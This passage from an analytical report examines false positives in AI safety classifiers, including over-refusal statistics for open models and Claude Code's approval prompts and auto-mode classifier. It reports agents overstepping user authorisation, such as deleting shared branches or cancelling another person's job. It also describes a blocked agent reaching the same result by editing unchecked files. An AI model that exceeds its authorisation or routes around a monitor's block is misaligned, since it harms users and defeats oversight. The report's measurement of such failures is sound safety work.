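The earlier classifiers also had uneven effects. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. The limits on AI development affected only 0.03% of traffic, but they could still matter a great deal to a few people. If the affected researchers sent 0.1% of all requests, Fable 5 would have weakened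 its answers to nearly a third of theirs.

Concentration also affects who benefits when a company improves one classifier. Suppose requests about biology cause 80% of fallbacks in a chat app, where many people ask about their health, but only 10% among developers using the API. Cutting biology fallbacks by 85% would reduce all fallbacks by 68% in the app but by only 8.5% for the developers, so the company could truthfully announce a large improvement that many of its customers would hardly notice.

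A more useful report would give separate false positive rates for biologists, security staff and other groups, and the number of users who are blocked in most of their sessions. A company could estimate these from samples of traffic, but someone would still have to decide which blocked requests were harmless.

### Complaints, verified access and switching

Anthropic's customers cannot turn off its classifiers, so those who find the false positives intolerable have to complain, apply for a version with fewer restrictions, or use another company's model.

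Verified access resembles an authorised bypass in a process plant. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security organisations access to some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. When Fable 5.1 came out, the company planned to add its Mythos models to the programme soon. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved researchers use Mythos 5.1 for professional biology while the other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed that programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September.

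The threshold formula supports this approach. If vetting makes harmful requests ten times rarer in a group, the likelihood ratio needed to justify a block rises about tenfold. Professionals also lose more from each wrongly blocked request, which raises the threshold further. A vetted organisation could still have a dishonest employee or a stolen account, so raising the threshold is safer than switching the classifier off.

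These programmes can help only the people they admit. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a biologist elsewhere had to use a weaker model for research. The share of eligible users who apply would be a good measure of how many professionals find the standard safeguards too strict, though it would miss those who don't apply because they expect to be rejected or can't wait for a decision.

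The evidence that false positives make customers switch is weak. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one person's account of what customers wanted, with no figures for how many switched. Perla's business also benefits when customers use several models, and his customers may already have been more willing to switch than most.

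Customers had reasons besides false positives to look elsewhere that summer. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, Anthropic had withdrawn it for almost three weeks, and business users objected to a rule requiring Anthropic to keep their data for 30 days. The September release addressed price, data retention and false positives at once, so nobody could tell from a later change in customer numbers which of them mattered.

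Anthropic's own behaviour is somewhat better evidence that false positives were harming its business. Between June and September it made one hidden safeguard visible, narrowed two classifiers and expanded verified access. It described the September changes as a response to customer feedback. But it had promised at launch to reduce false positives as its methods improved, so it might have made these changes even if no customers had left.

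Anthropic could measure switching directly. The August update changed biology blocks sharply and other blocks very little, so the company could compare retention before and after it among biology users and similar users in other fields. Releasing an improved classifier to randomly chosen accounts first would be a stronger test, since accounts with and without it would face the same prices and competitors.

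### Comparing other models

Cunningham and colleagues write that OpenAI also screens requests in two steps, with a fast filter that looks for a sensitive topic and a classifier that uses more compute and runs only when necessary. A fair comparison of Fable 5 with a model from OpenAI or Google would need the same measure from each company, such as the share of sessions with an intervention, and a similar mix of users. A company with fewer biologists among its customers would report fewer blocks even with an identical classifier.

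Researchers can test openly available models on identical prompts, so differences between users do not affect the comparison. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 such models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. The rates below come from OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes many harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
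| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

These refusals come from the models' own training instead of a separate classifier, and the prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, so the rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. But they show that a model that refuses more harmless prompts is not necessarily safer. Qwen-2.5-7B made fewer errors of both kinds than Llama-3-8B, and Airavata-7B refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts while still giving unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones.

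Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two kinds of error (r = −0.032), though with so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. Raising the threshold on any one classifier still lets more harm through, even if a rival's classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds.

### Meta's higher threshold for removing posts

In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would accept more missed violations in return for fewer false positives. It said in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that its systems would require much higher confidence before taking down a post. They would concentrate on serious violations such as terrorism and fraud, and act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals had been mistakes, a predictive value of 80% to 90%.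 Because it removed less than 1% of all content, the mistaken removals were at most about 0.2% of everything posted.

In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, a relative increase of roughly 30% to 50%.

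These figures are consistent with a higher threshold, which should reduce mistaken removals and leave more harmful posts online. They do not show that the remaining removals were more accurate. If Meta had removed half as many posts of every kind, its mistakes would also have halved, but the share of removals that were correct would not have changed. The amount of violent material people post also varies from quarter to quarter, and Meta relaxed some of its rules in the same month, so some posts that once counted as violations no longer did.

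## Approval prompts and automatic blocks on AI coding agents

Programmers can tell Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to stop asking them for permission, and many do, although customers cannot switch off the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, where one bad command can delete a week's work or publish a password. Claude Code therefore began as a read-only tool. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, it asked for the user's approval before changing a file or running anything except a few safe commands.

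Manual mode still works roughly this way. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. Anthropic has published records of how users answer and avoid these prompts, an experiment on how well people review commands, and error rates for the classifier that now does most of the reviewing.

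### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. If a prompt counts as an alarm, every prompt about a harmless command is a false positive. If users always judged correctly, at most 3% of the August prompts would have been for dangerous commands.

Users don't always judge correctly, though. In the experiment described below, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If ordinary users did no better and 10% of prompts concerned dangerous commands, correct refusals would make up only 1.4% of answers. A refusal also doesn't prove that a command was dangerous, because a user may reject a harmless command that seems clumsy.

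Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, and points out that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual actions. Users therefore don't approve everything they see. But they can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so they would probably reject more plans than actions even if they read both carefully.

Better evidence that most prompts are unnecessary comes from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage, and has to ask before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that can answer these requests instead of the user. It approves about 99% of them, and fatigue can't explain that rate as it could for a person. It also caught 90.3% of invented cases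 in which an agent overstepped its instructions. If it caught dangerous requests at that rate in real use, they could make up only about 1% of all requests, but the invented cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

### How users avoid the prompts

Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Users can escape the prompts in several ways, and Anthropic measured these with different denominators:

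| What users did | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Started with permission checks bypassed | 25% | Interactive sessions |
| Had ever bypassed checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
| Had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands | 49.5% | Active users of the command-line version, June 2026 |

The 25% figure is the best guide to how often the protection is missing altogether. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

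Some of these rules are narrow, such as one that lets the agent run a code formatter, but others remove most of the protection. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any command starting with the name of a programming language, such as Python. An agent can write a Python program to do almost anything, so the second type gives it nearly as much freedom as the first. The wording suggests that both percentages are shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the users with rules, about a quarter of active users have a broad one.

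Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits at OpenAI. Some users switched to a mode with no sandbox, and "a sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with restrictions turned off.

Users also turn off the prompts for reasons other than annoyance. Anthropic recommends bypassing checks only on isolated machines, and some of the 25% of sessions may have followed that advice. Other users turn the prompts off because they trust the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and Anthropic says that experienced users do so roughly twice as often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more while it is working, so some of them have replaced approving actions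 in advance with stepping in during the work.

Users of Cursor, a rival coding tool, gave up a different check even faster. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of developers who let agents save changes to a project's history without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. A better model came out at the same time, which suggests people were relying on the agent's competence.

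A sandbox can make many approval prompts unnecessary while keeping the protection. When Anthropic added a sandbox that let Claude Code write inside the project folder but blocked network access by default, prompts fell by 84%. Similarly, a slow mode for machine setup gives workers less reason to defeat the guard.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

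The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer like these testers after the classifier would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

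Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Based on the alarm experiments, we would expect a poor response, because almost every earlier prompt had been harmless. However, fatigue may not explain the entire drop. Unless the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through quickly from the start.

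The experiment has other weaknesses. Anthropic sells the classifier and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers' own code was not at risk, and they may have assumed that no command could do real damage in a test environment. A programmer working on a company's live database would have more reason to read each command. Anthropic also used clearly dangerous commands, so the 89% may not apply to subtler mistakes.

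Most importantly, the comparison omits false-positive rates, which would show how many harmless commands the testers refused and how many the classifier blocked in the same sessions. A fair comparison would include them, because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless.

Figures from elsewhere suggest that the classifier would still do better. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, which is the refusal rate for all prompts in ordinary use, they would be about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. The classifier, which catches 89% of dangerous commands, would have to block about 20% of harmless ones to have a ratio that low. In Anthropic's measurement on its own staff's work, it blocked 0.4%.

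Bypassing makes manual prompts even less effective. If prompts catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when they are on, and a quarter of sessions skip them, they catch about 10% overall. This estimate assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in sessions with and without prompts, and it leaves out the effect of broad allow-rules.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. Comparing how common serious harm was across all sessions would require the rate at which sessions in each mode were flagged. For example, if the system had flagged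 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would have made up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions.

### Auto mode's two stages

Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026. In August it began making the mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and newer versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, but the classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

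The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier commands, where an attacker could hide instructions. Auto mode suspends a user's broadest allow-rules because they would let the most dangerous commands run without the classifier's review.

As in Anthropic's screening of chat requests, a cheap first check passes anything suspicious to a more careful second one. The first stage gives a one-word answer and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second stage sees the same information but reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured both:

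| | False-positive rate on 10,000 real actions | Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate on 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting a project's shared branches after a vague request to tidy up.

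The second stage lets through about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, but also some dangerous ones. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, then in a million actions the second stage would prevent about 81,000 false blocks and add about 10 misses. It would be worth having unless a miss was at least 7,800 times as bad as a false block. The case for it is stronger when counting users who would turn the classifier off if it blocked one harmless action in twelve.

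OpenAI made a similar choice for an AI agent that reviews code. It accepted that the agent would find slightly fewer bugs so that developers would trust the ones it reported. OpenAI reasoned that users bypass a system that is slow or noisy.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% because it is based on only 52 cases, 9 of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over repeated runs. The second stage can only add misses, because it rechecks only what the first stage flagged. How many it adds is uncertain, since the difference between the two rates is about five actions.

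Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Collecting more cases the same way would not fix this. If employees overlook dangerous actions as often as the testers did, the sample leaves out most of them, and the classifier may also be worse at recognising the ones people miss.

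A smaller problem is that the 0.4% false-positive rate is based on about 40 blocks among actions by Anthropic's own staff, and the company doesn't explain how it judged these actions harmless. If it counted every block as a mistake, the true rate would be slightly lower. Programmers elsewhere may also do different work, so the rate may not apply to them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers the 17% miss rate a big improvement for people who bypass all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

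### Why an independent test found 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, their set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The agent had to delete old branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. Each request covered some items but not others with very similar names. In one, the user asked the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812, and the agent had to leave alone someone else's job with the same ticket number.

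The agent tried 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe ones (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%). The rate of unsafe actions let through is about 5 times Anthropic's, and the rate of safe actions blocked is about 50 times Anthropic's.

File edits explain part of the difference in misses. The agent made 93 of its changes by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode never checks, and 51 of these were unsafe. Among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). Including the unchecked edits therefore raises the overall miss rate and lowers the overall false-positive rate.

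The gap could matter less in practice than in this test, which kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it edited the list directly. Many companies keep such records on a remote server, so the agent would need to use a command that the classifier checks to change them. But Ji and colleagues point out that some teams keep the settings for live systems in project files.

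Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of actions. Anthropic's 10,000 actions were ordinary work, most of it presumably routine. In AmPermBench, even the safe actions deleted, cancelled or restarted something. When requests concerned live or shared systems, the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Both results can be right. If 1% of ordinary harmless actions resembled those in AmPermBench, and the classifier blocked 32% of them, those blocks alone would produce a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Programmers who maintain live systems would then get most of the false blocks, much as biologists did with Fable 5.

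The test ran only one model, once per request, and relied on another model to judge whether each action was safe. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44. When auto mode blocked a command that covered several services, the agent often retried the services one at a time, which raised the count of false blocks. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no checks, too small a difference to be sure that auto mode helped overall.

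A later paper, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested commands whose danger is hidden. The same command can be safe in one project and destructive in another, depending on the code it runs. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless code. Auto mode blocked the necessary command in 4 of the safe twins (3.9%), while 64 of the dangerous tasks (62.7%) ended in harm.

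Wu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI and used a Chinese model as the agent, so their results reflect auto mode's design more than the product itself. They then replaced the classifier with their own system, which runs each command in a copy of the project, checks what changed, and undoes the command if the result is unacceptable. Harm fell to 7 of 102 tasks, and false blocks fell to 2. A stricter reviewer that judged from the conversation alone reduced harm to about 18% of dangerous tasks but blocked 62% of the safe twins.

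Running a command in a copy first can reduce both misses and false blocks, which moving a threshold cannot do. It takes a few seconds per command, and it can't undo anything that leaves the copy, such as an email. Anthropic has made smaller changes in the same direction. It now tells its classifier whether a repository is public before the agent sends code there, and whether there is unsaved work before the agent runs a command that would discard it. After changes like these, misses on attacks designed by the testing company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic gives no figure for the effect on false blocks.

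### Figures from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor also publish how often their reviewers block an agent, but they count all blocks, whether right or wrong:

| System | Published figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | About 1% blocked (7 of 720) | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| Codex | 0.07% blocked (7 of 10,000) | All actions |
| Cursor | About 4% blocked | Actions that the classifier reviewed |
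| Cursor | About 7% with an interruption | Chats in the automatic review mode |
| Claude Code at Gusto | About 10% with a block | Sessions |

Trębacz and colleagues took both Codex figures from the same snapshot of 10,000 actions. Most actions stay inside the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer checks only those that would otherwise have stopped to ask the user. A company can make its block rate look about 14 times lower by calculating it as a share of all actions instead of only the reviewed ones.

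*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports the Cursor figures and adds that some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The 4% for Cursor is higher than the 1% for Codex, but Cursor's reviewer may receive riskier actions, because allow-lists and a sandbox handle most commands first. Comparing the products' false-positive rates would require running all of them on the same harmless actions.

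### How false blocks add up

If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of a false block and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 checks is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

The average would be 0.8 false blocks per session, or 17 with the first stage alone. If false blocks cluster in certain kinds of work, the 55% figure would be lower, but the averages would not change.

Only about 10% of sessions at Gusto contain a block, so either most sessions have far fewer than 200 checks or the blocks are concentrated in a small share of sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes one Gusto engineer who works in bursts of about twenty minutes, which would make long sessions less typical.

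The harm from a false block depends on whether the agent can keep working. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, told Vorwerck that he or she started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. If a false block had stopped the agent at 11 p.m., it would have lost six hours of work. Because auto mode lets the agent try another approach, a false block usually leads to only one extra attempt.

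Claude Code returns to asking the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take an average of 5,000 checks of harmless actions. They would take about 235 checks at the first stage's rate of 8.5%, and about 63 at the 31.9% in AmPermBench. The limit of 20 therefore suits long sessions only if the false-positive rate is very low.

An agent's second attempt usually resembles its first, so a classifier that wrongly blocked the first may well block the second. Three false blocks in a row are therefore more likely than if errors were independent, in which case they would almost never happen. In the Codex snapshot, the agent found another way after four of the seven blocked requests and asked the user after the other three. If the same proportion held for auto mode's false blocks, the chance that at least one interrupts a 200-check session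 would fall from 55% to about 29%. Seven cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of those blocks were probably correct.

Retrying also carries a risk that a full stop avoids, because after a correct block the agent may find another way to do the same harm. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the classifier blocks a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent can get the same result by editing the list of jobs, which nobody checks. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, and the limit on repeated blocks is partly there in case it tries.

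### Whether users leave auto mode on

The limited evidence so far is favourable. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. Trębacz and colleagues report that most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by text processed, is in the automatic review mode. Anthropic's Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar told Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode in Claude Code. These users are the developers' own staff and a customer that Anthropic chose to feature, so they may be more patient than most.

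Some users want more checking for sensitive work. In Vorwerck's interviews, an engineer at Gusto goes back to approving each command by hand when working on live systems. The Nuro engineer does the same before the agent posts a review of a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. They accept prompts where a mistake would be serious and the prompts are few enough to read.

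Anthropic could test the effect on how often users disable checks by comparing the current share of sessions that start with all checks bypassed with the 25% it reported in August. Part of any fall would come from the new default, since many people never change a setting. Anthropic would learn more by comparing how many users switch to bypassing after a false block with how many similar users do so without one.

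## How labels based on judgement change the measurement of false positives

When a plant shuts down unexpectedly, engineers can look up the pressure at that moment. If the trip point was 48 bar and the record shows 41, the trip was spurious. There is no comparable measurement of harm for a blocked request to an AI model, so the only way to check a judgement that the request was harmful is to have another person or model judge it.

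Every false-positive rate for an AI classifier depends on the judgement of the people or model that applied a policy to label each case "harmful" or "harmless". The 81% miss rate in the independent test of Claude Code's auto mode also depends on an AI model's judgements. The person who checked a sample of them sometimes disagreed with the model, and either could have been wrong.

### Why labellers disagree

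Some disagreement comes from carelessness. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the US to rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They discarded the ratings of 19 of them (15%), including some who worked suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label.

The same person can give different answers to the same question. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, studied 1.8 million online comments that labellers had marked as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeat ratings. On comments that 55% to 60% of labellers called toxic, people contradicted their own earlier answer 29% of the time.

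Labellers may also lack the context they need. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) describe ASIMOV, a robot-safety benchmark from Google DeepMind that pairs the same kind of instruction with different situations. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg might suit a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not a robot butler clearing the dining table. To make some questions harder, they had a language model extend the situation with a sentence that reversed the right answer.

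A labeller who sees only one request from a long conversation may be missing a sentence that would change the label. Anthropic notes that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, so a question about venom could come from a drug researcher or a poisoner. Auto mode's mistakes about what a user had consented to are similar, because the same command can be fine with permission and harmful without it.

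Careful labellers with all the context can still disagree about what is harmful. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these causes apart using only the labels. For each annotator in the DICES data, they trained a simple model to predict that person's "unsafe" labels from features of the conversation, such as the chatbot changing the subject. They then compared each model's rules with those of a model trained on expert labels.

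Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, and the policy didn't say whether that was acceptable. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest, millennials tended to call the conversation unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it.

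Oesterling and colleagues recommend clearer instructions for people who misunderstood the task, a clearer policy where the wording is vague, and deliberation where values differ. They admit that vague wording and different values are hard to separate, because whoever clarifies a policy has to take a side. In tests on AI labellers, their simple models predicted 71% to 83% of the labels correctly, so some of the apparent differences between people may be modelling errors.

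### What a majority vote hides

Companies usually reduce several ratings to one label by majority vote. Gordon and colleagues measured how much disagreement this hides, after first removing people's inconsistency with themselves. If a labeller departs from their usual answer with probability p, two answers from the same person conflict with probability

r = 2p(1 − p)

For the comments on which people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, p, the chance that a label differs from the labeller's own usual judgement, is about 18%. If six of ten labellers call such a comment toxic, correcting for this inconsistency changes the split from 60–40 to about 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains.

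Gordon and colleagues then imagined a classifier that always gives the majority's answer. It would get a perfect score under ordinary scoring. When they scored it against each labeller's usual answer, only 77% of its "toxic" marks were correct, and it missed 51% of the cases in which an individual would have said "toxic". The same kind of classifier was right 99.7% of the time at choosing the intended meaning of a word.

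A real toxicity model had a miss rate of 17% against majority labels and 50% against individual labels. Its predictive value fell only from 53% to 51%. A developer who looked only at majority labels would therefore have greatly underestimated how much the model missed according to individual readers.

These extra misses are mostly minority opinions, and no classifier that gives one answer per comment could satisfy everyone. Some are probably still careless rating errors. Gordon and colleagues checked their correction on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times. It closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy measured against single ratings and accuracy measured against people's usual answers.

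In the DICES data, whether a conversation was labelled unsafe often depended on who labelled it. In-house safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The experts considered 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd did not, and the crowd considered 4% unsafe when the experts did not.

Aroyo and colleagues aimed for a sample with equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts marked exactly half as unsafe, a classifier that always agreed with the experts would have a false-positive rate of 0% by their labels and 39% by the crowd's. A classifier that always agreed with the crowd would miss 60% of the conversations the experts marked unsafe.

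The gap should be smaller in ordinary use, because these conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot. The experts also write the guidelines for labellers, so they may have noticed violations that the crowd didn't know about. If so, better training for the crowd would remove some of the disagreement.

### Labels made by AI models

AI models now do much of this labelling. Recent studies suggest that they agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges and three people rated the harmfulness of 80 examples. For ratings of final answers, the average correlation was 0.82 between an AI judge and a person, and 0.78 between two people. This supports using AI judges in place of human ones, but it doesn't show that either group was right.

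People still disagree when they are given the policy. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings, had ten people check each sampled item against the relevant rule. Individual answers matched the AI-made label 81.6% of the time. Agreement was highest for simple requests (88.1%) and lower for requests the researchers had refined or disguised as an attack (82.8%).

*IndicSafe* (2026) reports similar results for model answers in South Asian languages. Agreement between an AI judge and people was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised kappa to 0.67. The paper concludes that many of the disagreements are borderline cases, though such a small rise is weak evidence for that.

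AI judges also disagree with each other. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. These models were older and some were small, so current ones may agree more. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), all three AI judges agreed on only 22.4% of items. For some models, the choice of judge determined whether a safety patch appeared to help or harm.

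Refusals are easier to recognise than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two AI judges across 21 models. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless prompts were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990), but their estimates of how often it answered harmful prompts unsafely were much less correlated (r = 0.356). On one set of hateful prompts, one judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe, and the other rated 1.12% unsafe.

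The judges' strong agreement was only about whether the model had refused. The benchmarks had already labelled the prompts as harmless, and whether each refusal was a false positive still depended on those labels.

### Physical hazards also need judgement

The ASIMOV benchmarks draw on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals, so many of their situations come from real accidents. But no hospital record shows whether a robot's proposed action would have made the accident more or less likely, so people have to judge that.

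For the second version, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, asked five people about each written scenario and each video, and removed items on which the five disagreed too much. Videos needed 60% agreement, and images, which showed objects a robot should not handle, needed 80%. Five people answering a yes-or-no question always reach 60%, so the 60% threshold could remove videos only on questions with more than two answers.

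People also had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury in each video. Jindal and colleagues dropped any video for which the answers had a standard deviation of one second or more. People can therefore disagree about when a robot has to act even when the physical hazard is visible.

Removing disputed items makes sense when the aim is to test whether a model recognises clear hazards. But a false-positive rate measured on the remaining items doesn't cover the disputed cases, which a working robot would still have to handle.

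In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), human experts and an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed 1,697 such labels for robot scenarios. They disagreed about a label, or agreed that it was wrong, in 152 cases (9.0%). After another expert review, the researchers revised 71 of these and removed 65.

That is about half the rate at which people disagreed with BabelSafe's labels for text, which fits the idea that physical hazards are easier to judge. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the judges were experts in one study and paid crowd workers in the other.

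### How label errors distort the measured rates

Even accurate labellers can make a good classifier look terrible when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are harmful. Labellers recognise 95% of the harmful items and wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Actually harmful (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Actually harmless (99,900) | 999 | 98,901 |

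Of the 1,094 items labelled harmful, only 95 (8.7%) really are. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 truly harmful items. Measured against the labels, it would appear to miss 999 of 1,094 harmful items, or 91%.

A classifier that had learned to copy the labellers exactly, mistakes included, would look perfect:

| Classifier | True miss rate | Measured miss rate | True false-positive rate | Measured false-positive rate |
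|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 91% | 0% | 0.005% |
| Copies the labellers | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

A company that used these labels to choose between the two would pick the one that wrongly stops 999 harmless items. This could happen in practice, because developers often train and test a classifier on labels from the same people or the same AI model.

Label errors that are independent of the classifier's errors distort the measured false-positive rate much less. If a classifier flags 0.4% of harmless items at random, its measured rate would still be about 0.4%, because only about four of its 400 false positives would also be mislabelled. Its measured miss rate would be badly wrong, though, for the same reason as the perfect classifier's.

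Having new labellers recheck the items labelled harmful can improve the labels with little extra work, because they review 1,094 items instead of 100,000. If they had the same error rates as the first labellers and made mistakes independently, about 90 harmful items and 10 harmless ones would keep the "harmful" label. But some requests mislead almost everyone. If a tenth of labelling errors affected both labellers at once, about 108 harmless items would keep the label, and fewer than half of the "harmful" labels would be right.

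### Correcting the count of harmful items

If a company knows how often its labellers make each kind of error, it can estimate the true base rate without finding the individual mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published the standard method in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. Let a be the share of items labelled harmful, b the true base rate, m the labellers' miss rate and f their false-positive rate. Harmful labels come from harmful items that the labellers recognise and from harmless ones that they mislabel:

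a = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f

Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:
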